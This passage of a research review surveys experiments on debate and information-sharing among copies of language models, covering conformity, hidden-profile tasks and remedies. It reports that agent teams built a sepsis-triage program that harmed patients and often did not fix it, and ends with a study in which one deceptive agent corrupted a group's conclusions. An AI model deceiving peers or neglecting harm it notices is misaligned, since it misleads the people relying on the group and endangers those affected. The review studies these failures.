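Suppose five copies each start with an urn of three red balls, for the right answer, and two blue ones. Each copy has a 60% chance of drawing red and answering correctly. On average, three of the five answers are red. Adding a ball for each answer then gives an urn with six red balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, all five copies might draw red and rise to 80%, or all might draw blue and fall to 30%. The average over all possible debates stays at 60% however long they continue.

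A majority vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time. If the copies exchange answers once, draw again and then vote, the figure falls to 67%. An unlucky first round now affects all five urns, so the vote cancels out fewer mistakes.

Choi and colleagues describe the urn rule as Bayesian updating. It is, but the copy is learning how often copies give each answer, and not which answer is right. A Bayesian dialogue concerns the second question, and average belief behaves differently there. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy, and Ann hears the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. Averaged over all patients, her probability of illness stays at 50%. But her probability for whichever answer is true rises from 50% to an average of

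$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Messages that carry evidence always raise this average, for the same reason that they lower expected squared error in Aaronson's proof. The average never rises in the urn model, because the copies do not treat each other's answers as evidence about the question.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each of the five copies is independently right 60% of the time. A Bayesian who knew this and saw all five answers would adopt the majority's answer and be right 68% of the time, the same as a majority vote. Exchanging only answers therefore cannot do better than voting in this example. To do better, the copies have to exchange something more, such as reasoning that the others can check.

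In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies hardly changed from round to round. That fits the urn model, but it would also fit copies that follow good and bad arguments equally.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop copies from abandoning a correct answer, the Qwen debaters reached 83% accuracy after five rounds, compared with 71% in an ordinary debate. This method only works when the answer is already known, and part of the gain comes from giving each copy several attempts and keeping its first success. They then tested two rules that need no answer key. One lets a copy keep its answer if it matched the previous majority, and the other makes it adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised accuracy after five rounds to between 75% and 76%, below the 77% from voting without debate.

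### When one good answer can spread

Other theorists have reached more hopeful conclusions by assuming that copies learn from what the responses mean. Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu developed an account of this kind in 2024, and Hu and colleagues another in 2025. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set out the later version. It assumes that every response reflects a hidden *concept* $\theta$, such as a way of understanding the question. After reading the question $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a copy gives each concept a weight proportional to

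$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta),$$

and its next answer follows these weights.

Hu and colleagues call a response a correct seed if it fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. They prove that if there is at least one correct seed, the next round's answers are more likely to be right than they would have been without one. Under some further conditions, the final result of the debate is also right more often than a vote on the first answers.

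The first of these theorems compares debates that have a seed with debates that don't, so it does not show that the seed wins. Suppose one copy gives an argument that is ten times as likely under the right reading of the question as under a wrong one, and four other copies give answers that are each twice as likely under the wrong reading. The product favours the wrong reading by 16 to 10. A complete proof, which might be a thousand times as likely under the right reading, would outweigh the four. The formula also treats the responses as independent given the concept, but copies share many of their errors, so a single misunderstanding can count four times. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that Estornell and Liu found a "tyranny of the majority" in their debates, in which copies in the minority tended to conform whether or not the majority was right.

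Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories describe different situations. Debate among interchangeable copies neither helps nor hurts on average, but debate can help when one agent has a good argument that the others lack, so they propose debating only when this seems likely. One agent, the leader, first answers alone. It consults others only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer show that it was unsure, and then one at a time, first a critic and then a supporter. In their tests, this method beat both voting and ordinary debate on every reasoning task, while using about 1.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as a single answer.

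They also prove a minimum gain in the leader's accuracy. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, the other agents have a good argument on half of those, and hearing it raises the leader's chance of being right by 30 percentage points, then the leader's overall accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting agents who have no good argument does no harm, which is often false in ordinary debates.

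### Debate against thinking again

A copy that changes its answer after a debate might have changed it anyway if someone had asked it to reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this with teams of ten copies over three rounds. In the debates, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In a second condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer and revised it. In a third, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone has an effect. In every condition, the most common answer at the end became the team's final answer.

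| Questions | Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Maths | Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
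| Science, logic and accounting | Llama 3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate was never the best condition, though the differences for Llama were too small to be statistically significant. Debate also used 2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, mostly because the copies had to read so much.

The debates did produce more agreement. On the second set of questions, an average of 90% of the Qwen copies gave the same final answer after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone, but the debaters' vote was six points less accurate. Having each copy read two peers instead of nine hardly reduced conformity on the maths problems and never made debate more accurate than revising alone.

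The models failed in different ways. On maths, Ministral copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' answers, while those that had a wrong answer corrected it only 11% of the time. For Qwen the figures were 7% and 19%, so its copies were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Their vote was still less accurate than the vote of copies that revised alone, probably because reading the same messages made their remaining errors more alike, so voting cancelled out fewer of them.

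The design may understate what debate can do. Each copy saw at most 140 tokens of another's reasoning, which may have left out the steps it needed to check. Copies could also write no more than 350 tokens per turn on the maths problems, so some of the large gain from revising may come from having more tokens to work with.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, a larger model from 2024. The copies answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy answered those questions again in three trials, each time starting from its own first answer. It reconsidered alone in one trial, saw the others' answers in another, and saw their answers and reasoning in the third.

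| Second attempt | Copies that changed their answer | Accuracy of one copy on disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Seeing answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

More than a third of the answers changed with no outside influence, so attributing every change to the other debaters greatly overstates their effect. On the same benchmark, the rate of these uninfluenced changes was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

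Reading the others' reasoning made individual copies more accurate than reconsidering alone, but the group's vote was no more accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the others' reasoning changed the group's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

### Reasons, numbers and social pressure

Hao and colleagues also looked at the copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. After seeing only the others' answers, 29% of these copies (960) switched to one of those answers. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 copies kept their answer at that stage but switched once they saw the others' reasoning. Of these, 146 moved to the right answer and 166 moved away from it, so seeing the reasoning was no more likely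 to correct a mistake than to cause one.

Whether a copy ends up right depends heavily on how many of its peers are right. About half of the copies that stuck to a wrong answer had no correct peer to learn from. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues chose the four peers' answers themselves. The copy was right 6% of the time when no peer was right, only 14% when one was right and the other three were wrong, 61% when two were right and 89% when three were.

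They then gave models a wrong answer from one invented peer and varied what came with it. They picked questions on which GPT-4o seemed likely to adopt the peer's answer, so the percentages are useful only for comparison with each other.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| The answer with general text that solves nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
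| The answer with a plausible but false argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

All three models gave in most often to the false argument, so the content of a message affects them. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus also gave in more often to text with no argument about the question than to the bare answer. The experiment did not hold length constant, so the longer messages may have been more persuasive partly because they were longer.

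*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examines when a copy settles on its answer. The experimenters made models answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. When debate changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer, this immediate answer already matched the later one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when the model changed its answer by reflecting alone. The difference also appeared in a Llama and a Gemma model, though it was much smaller for Llama. So the reasoning a copy writes after a debate is often not what changed its answer. This doesn't show that the change was unreasonable, because someone who reads a sound proof may also be convinced before writing anything down.

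*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested all ten groups of three that can be formed from GPT-4o-mini, a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model, with repeats allowed. Across three benchmarks, debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 21 of 30 cases. The changes ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 5.6. The group with three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model, moved by less than one point on every benchmark. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating. Overall, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

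Models in these groups were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Social pressure could produce this pattern, but a Bayesian would also give way more readily when more people disagreed with her, because each of them might know something. The experimenters then told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. If the models had been deliberately trading accuracy for agreement, this should have made them keep more of their right answers. Instead, they gave up right answers just as often, and in many cases more often.

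A cleaner test of social influence keeps the question the same and changes the relationship between the debaters. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* does this by adding statements to the prompts about how the agents regard, trust or respond to each other. In one experiment, three models with 32 to 141 billion parameters debated 1,000 questions. When the prompt described their influence on each other as fully positive instead of fully negative, the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimity rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of those unanimous answers that were correct fell from 67% to 58%. As a share of all disputed questions, correct unanimous answers therefore roughly doubled, from 23% to 45%, and wrong ones nearly tripled, from 11% to 32%.

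The models may only have been following an instruction to take each other seriously. Even so, the statements about their relationships contained no evidence about the questions, and someone who saw only the unanimous answers would not know how much of the agreement those statements had caused. Across two teams and two sets of factual questions, telling the models that their relationships were fully positive led to lower accuracy than giving no statement in 10 of 12 comparisons. Telling them that their relationships were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12.

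### Newer models

Most of the evidence against debate comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models may be harder to sway. In Qian's debates about opinion questions, which included GPT-5.6 models, members changed their chosen option in only 4% to 5% of turns when two of them debated. Qian also asked two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, to rate how much they agreed with their own earlier statements after reading either a real objection or neutral filler of similar length. When both debaters had been mildly disagreeing, the objection still lowered Qwen's most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's rarely changed. These questions have no right answers, so the results don't show whether firmness makes a group more accurate.

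Ji's panel of three GPT-5.5 Chat copies judged whether a given text supports a claim, a question that has a right answer. Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below a single judge's to 8.5 points above it. Two gains and one loss were statistically reliable. However, the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini, so the gains may not have come from debate. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge on the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel did slightly worse than that judge.

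Much of the difference came from how readily each system accepted claims. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel recognised 76% of the supported claims and the single judge 58%, while both did about equally well on unsupported ones. On another, the panel's rate of catching unsupported claims was 11 percentage points higher, but its rate of recognising supported ones was seven points lower. Accepting claims more or less readily helps only if the single judge was too strict or too lenient.

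The order in which the three copies spoke also affected the panel's accuracy, which ranged from 73% to 81% on questions about scientific claims. Speaking order would make no difference among ideal Bayesians with the same evidence.

Neither study compares debate with a vote among copies of the same 2026 model. Yoa and colleagues' selective method shows that some form of discussion can beat voting, but it brings in other models only when the leader model is uncertain, and most debates don't work that way.

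### Mutual criticism in working teams

Companies increasingly use groups of models for projects, with agents dividing the work and reviewing each other's contributions. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reviews keep a team as careful as a single agent. In one task, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. A manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model, shared the files and the work.

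Teams generally sacrificed more safety than a single agent did, but a model's capability did not predict the size of the gap across tasks. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did, while the gap for the two weakest models was five points or less. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

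Srinivasan and colleagues tried having separate reviewers check each programmer's work, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the prompts told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped in some cases. The most reliable remedy was to provide a written safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it.

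The experiment measured how the agents balanced two goals, not whether they were right, and they were not debating a single answer. But it suggests one reason criticism can fail even when everyone has access to the same files. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and attempted a repair, the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task was no longer statistically significant.

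## Experiments in which each model holds different evidence

The debates in the previous section couldn't show whether discussion pools evidence, because every model had the same evidence. To test this, an experimenter has to give each model different facts. She can then score the group's consensus against the answer that all the facts together imply. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026), for example, four agents plan staffing for the following week, and each has one private fact about it. The group scores 0 if its average estimate stays where it started and 1 if it reaches the answer implied by all four facts.

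The experimenter can also give all the facts to one model. If that model fails too, it can't draw the right conclusion even with all the evidence. If it succeeds where the group failed, either a model in the group didn't share a fact or another model received the fact and misused it.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a group task now called a *hidden profile*. In this task, the facts everyone has favour a wrong option, while the facts that only one person has, taken together, favour the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado adapted these tasks for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025).

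In one of them, four agents choose between three places to go in an emergency. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
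- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. The facts in each pair are complements, because neither rules out an option on its own.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. They tested 15 models on it in groups of three or four. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single models with all the facts. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67%, while one such agent with all the facts reached 98%. Groups of GPT-5 Nano did no better after discussion than before.

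These figures measure what happens when the shared evidence is misleading, not how often groups fail on ordinary problems. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually got wrong when given only one agent's share.

People also find hidden profiles hard. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. For GPT-4.1 agents, discussion raised accuracy from 1% to 23%, while agents given all the facts scored 73%. Discussion therefore closed about half of the gap to full-information accuracy for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1.

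Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, reran the benchmark with 12 models and found the same difficulty in a newer one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 95% when given all the facts but only 43% when its copies held separate facts and took turns speaking.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Li and colleagues tested whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them by making every agent put everything it knew into its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4% to 93%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17% to 98%. The agents could draw the right conclusion once they had the facts, so the groups had failed mainly because their members did not share what they knew.

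In the agreement theorems, agents such as Ann and Ben know what the others could have observed. Nobody told the HiddenBench agents that their information might differ, and an agent that assumes everyone has read the same facts has little reason to repeat them. Less successful groups often agreed on an option before anyone mentioned the private facts. In more successful groups, agents pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

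Longer conversations didn't solve this. GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, though with only three tasks the difference could be chance. Larger groups seemed to do worse. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points for groups of three but by less than one point for groups of seven. However, each larger group size was tested on only five tasks, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

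A group may give a fact too little weight even after someone mentions it. Human groups give more weight to facts that more members knew from the start. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model that made decisions from facts labelled with the names of those who held them.

### Two halves of a map

The agents in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) knew from their instructions that their information differed. Each agent in a pair had a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half of the cells missing, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk in any way they liked for up to 50 turns.

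Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on mazes under three conditions. About half of the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with one complete map. About a third did significantly worse when working alone with both partial maps. These models had all the evidence but failed to combine it. When each model worked with a copy of itself and each copy had one partial map, virtually all of the models did significantly worse than they had alone.

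Some pairs shared information but misunderstood each other. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave the row before the column and the other read the column first. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order. Ann and Ben had a similar problem when they disagreed about whether drizzle counts as rain. The theorems assume that a listener knows what an announcement means, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee that.

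The opening message strongly affected the results. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, describing its map and asking for the missing cells, while GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. Together, the two models covered an average of 77% of the distance to the goal when o3 went first and 62% when GPT-4.1 mini did. When the weaker model went first, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. Two weaker agents also did substantially better when o3 wrote the opening message and they then continued without it.

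### More turns with the same number of words

Agents that can ask questions should need fewer words, because they can find out what their partner needs. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) tested this with five games in which two players hold different information. Each player could use up to 128 tokens, divided equally over a conversation of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should never make players do worse, because they could always spread a two-turn conversation over 16 turns.

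Five models played 1,000 rounds of each game, and extra turns mostly didn't help. In the two games where one player described a picture and the other had to pick it out of several, every model did worse when allowed more turns, mainly because the players stopped before asking for the detail that would have settled the answer. In one of these games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of the 16 turns available, although the prompt told it not to finish until it was sure.

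The models also had difficulty choosing what to mention. In another game, each player saw a position from the same chess game, and they had to decide which came earlier. Counting the pieces is usually enough, since captured pieces don't come back, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro found this strategy. The other models tended to list apparently random parts of their boards.

Accuracy rose with more turns in a game where players looked for the one person on both of their lists. But a program that named a random person each turn improved in much the same way, and with 16 turns it beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

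Excessive politeness doesn't seem to explain these failures, since the Gemini 2.5 models in the chess game accepted correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones. People playing a similar picture game were right 86% to 91% of the time and together used only about 60 words per picture. They chose from more pictures than the models did, but could say as much as they liked.

### Correct probabilities that leave out the answer

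A group sometimes fails even though none of its members has made a mistake. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) designed tasks with exact Bayesian answers so they could separate the limits of a message format from the errors of the models using it.

In one task, three agents each read a sensor that correctly reports a machine's state 70% of the time. The readings are independent given the state, so multiplying the odds should give the pooled posterior. Two Qwen3.5 models reported exactly the right probabilities, and multiplying the odds gave the pooled posterior for all 32 patterns of readings, as expected for ideal reasoners.

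In another task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew what the shop had delivered. They had to decide whether the product met the customer's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature. The Qwen models again reported the correct probabilities, but combining them gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. When the agents passed on the specifications instead, they got all 60 right. Announcing probabilities for more rounds wouldn't have helped, because an agent, like the two people with fair coins, gives the same probability whichever connector it has seen.

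Chu and Shen also predicted how much this would reduce accuracy. They calculated how much information exact probabilities leave out in nine versions of a third task. For the larger Qwen model, the measured loss was within about 0.03 bits of the prediction in every version.

Sometimes, however, an agent has too many facts to send. In one experiment, one agent had a manual listing which error codes require a repair, and another knew which code had appeared. With a limit of 64 tokens, sending as many entries as would fit led to the right answer in 74 of 100 cases. When the second agent named the code first, the larger Qwen model was right in all 100. Naming the code first was unnecessary if a program compressed the whole manual to fit within the limit.

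In these tests, checking the messages as well as the answers helps distinguish a failure to disclose evidence from a failure to infer the answer from it. Gemma, a smaller model, failed to pass on the code in 32 of 50 cases. The larger Qwen model received a complete compressed manual with 1,024 entries but still gave three wrong answers out of 25. It got all 25 right when it was allowed to reason at greater length.

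### Announcing moves or probabilities

Agents that can't send all their evidence might do better by announcing probabilities than by announcing only their favoured answer. Shi and colleagues first examined this for ideal reasoners, using what they call chained parities. The three-coin example in the section on calibrated agents is a small case.

In general there are $K$ fair coins. Ann sees the odd-numbered ones and Ben the even-numbered ones. Let $b_j$ be $+1$ if coin $j$ lands heads and $-1$ if it lands tails, and let $S_j$ be the product $b_1 b_2 \cdots b_j$. The probability of the event is

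$$p^* = \frac12 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j S_j,$$

where the weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and add up to less than one half.

Ann first announces $\tfrac12 + \alpha_1 b_1$. The later terms all depend on Ben's first coin, so for her they average to zero. Ben works out $b_1$ from her number, multiplies it by his own $b_2$ to get $S_2$, and adds $\alpha_2 S_2$ to her number. Ann can then work out $S_2$ from his number and multiply it by $b_3$, and so on. This works as long as different sequences of coins never produce the same number. Each announcement reveals one new coin, and announcement $k$ lowers expected squared error by $\alpha_k^2$. With weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the excess over the pooled posterior's error falls from 0.0725 to 0.0325, then to 0.01, then to zero.

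If they say only whether the event is more likely than not, they never get past the first coin, as in the earlier example. After Ann's answer, Ben's posterior is

$$\frac12 + b_1(0.20 + 0.15\,b_2).$$

The bracket is always positive, so he repeats her answer. They are wrong in the quarter of cases where coin 2 is tails and coin 3 is heads, because the bracket in the pooled posterior is then $0.20 - 0.15 - 0.10 = -0.05$.

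Real models may misstate their probabilities, for instance because they are overconfident or defer too much to the previous speaker. Suppose the first coin is heads and the second is tails. Ann says 70%, and Ben should say 55%, but he always moves halfway towards her number and says 62.5%. In past cases with these two announcements, the event happened 55% of the time, so a program that has this record can replace his number with 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the right posterior whenever different posteriors lead to different reports. If Ben had repeated Ann's 70% regardless of his coin, no correction could have recovered the 55%.

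They then tested four GPT models on 30 mazes like those in *The Collaboration Gap*, with 10 runs of each. The agents discussed every move for four rounds, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Announcing probabilities worked no better than announcing moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, and slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini.

Shi and colleagues next trained a small neural network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities, using each new announcement and the one before it. For every model, the corrected probabilities led to at least twice as many solved mazes after four rounds as the uncorrected ones.

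Much of this gain may come from correcting the models' poor priors about the mazes, which requires no evidence from a partner. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a much simpler correction, replacing a model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever it favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4 nano, this did about as well as the trained network, so most of that model's gain came from the better prior. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the simple rule after several rounds, which suggests that the calibrated numbers also contained useful information.

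Shi and colleagues also let two of the models send their full responses, including their reasoning. They solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole map. It isn't clear whether the messages left out important cells or the recipients misread them. These agents saw only their partner's latest message, whereas those in *The Collaboration Gap* could read the whole conversation and often got most of the way to the goal. The result therefore doesn't show that agents should generally avoid exchanging reasons.

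### Comparing the remedies

The table lists remedies with reported success rates. The tasks differ in difficulty, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Remedy | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents that their information differs | GPT-4.1, three hidden profiles | 23% | 37% |
| Tell agents to share everything | GPT-4.1, three hidden profiles | 23% | 47% |
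| Have each agent share one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then vote | GPT-4.1, 18 hidden profiles | 4% | 80% |
| Put all facts into the first messages | GPT-4.1, 18 hidden profiles | 4% | 93% |
| Ask selected agents for new facts or explanations | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HiddenBench | 43% | 87% to 100% |
| Name the error code before the reply | Qwen3.5-27B, repair manual | 74% | 100% |
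| Send specifications instead of exact probabilities | Qwen3.5-27B, customer orders | 73% | 100% |

Changing the procedure helped more than changing the instructions. GPT-4.1 agents still failed more than half the time when Li and colleagues told them to share everything. Requiring each agent to state a fact or two before voting worked much better, even without telling the agents that their information differed. Prompting one agent to dissent was less reliable. It raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in GPT-4.1 groups but lowered it from 89% to 31% in Gemini 2.5 Flash groups.

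Babu and colleagues directed the discussion with a program that tracks each agent's stated probabilities and checks whether recent messages contain new facts. If they don't, the program asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact it hasn't yet shared. If the agents disagree, it can ask the one furthest from the group to explain why. The program makes four kinds of request, and removing the one that brings in quiet agents hurt results the most.

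Averaged over 12 models, the best version of this program reached 83%, compared with 70% for agents that had all the facts but didn't talk. This doesn't contradict the theorem that no discussion can beat the pooled posterior, because a model with all the facts can still reason badly. The comparison is also rough. The program's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that Babu and colleagues tested it on only 45 of the 65 tasks.

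These procedures mainly help when relevant facts go undisclosed, and they suit problems in which the decisive facts are few and short. Calibration corrects a model's reports about its own evidence, so it can help when the model's conclusion is wrong or its stated confidence is inaccurate. However, it requires a record of similar cases with known answers, and it can't recover a fact that has no effect on the probabilities, such as the connector type.

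More disclosure doesn't guarantee a better decision either. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* cites an experiment in which a language model led discussions among people. The participants shared more information, but their final decisions didn't improve.

Exchanging facts also makes the group depend on whoever holds the important ones. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents could combine their local evidence and recover the truth, but a single deceptive agent with key evidence seriously disrupted this. Honest agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the group less likely to agree on the false answer, but left it uncertain rather than leading it to the right one.
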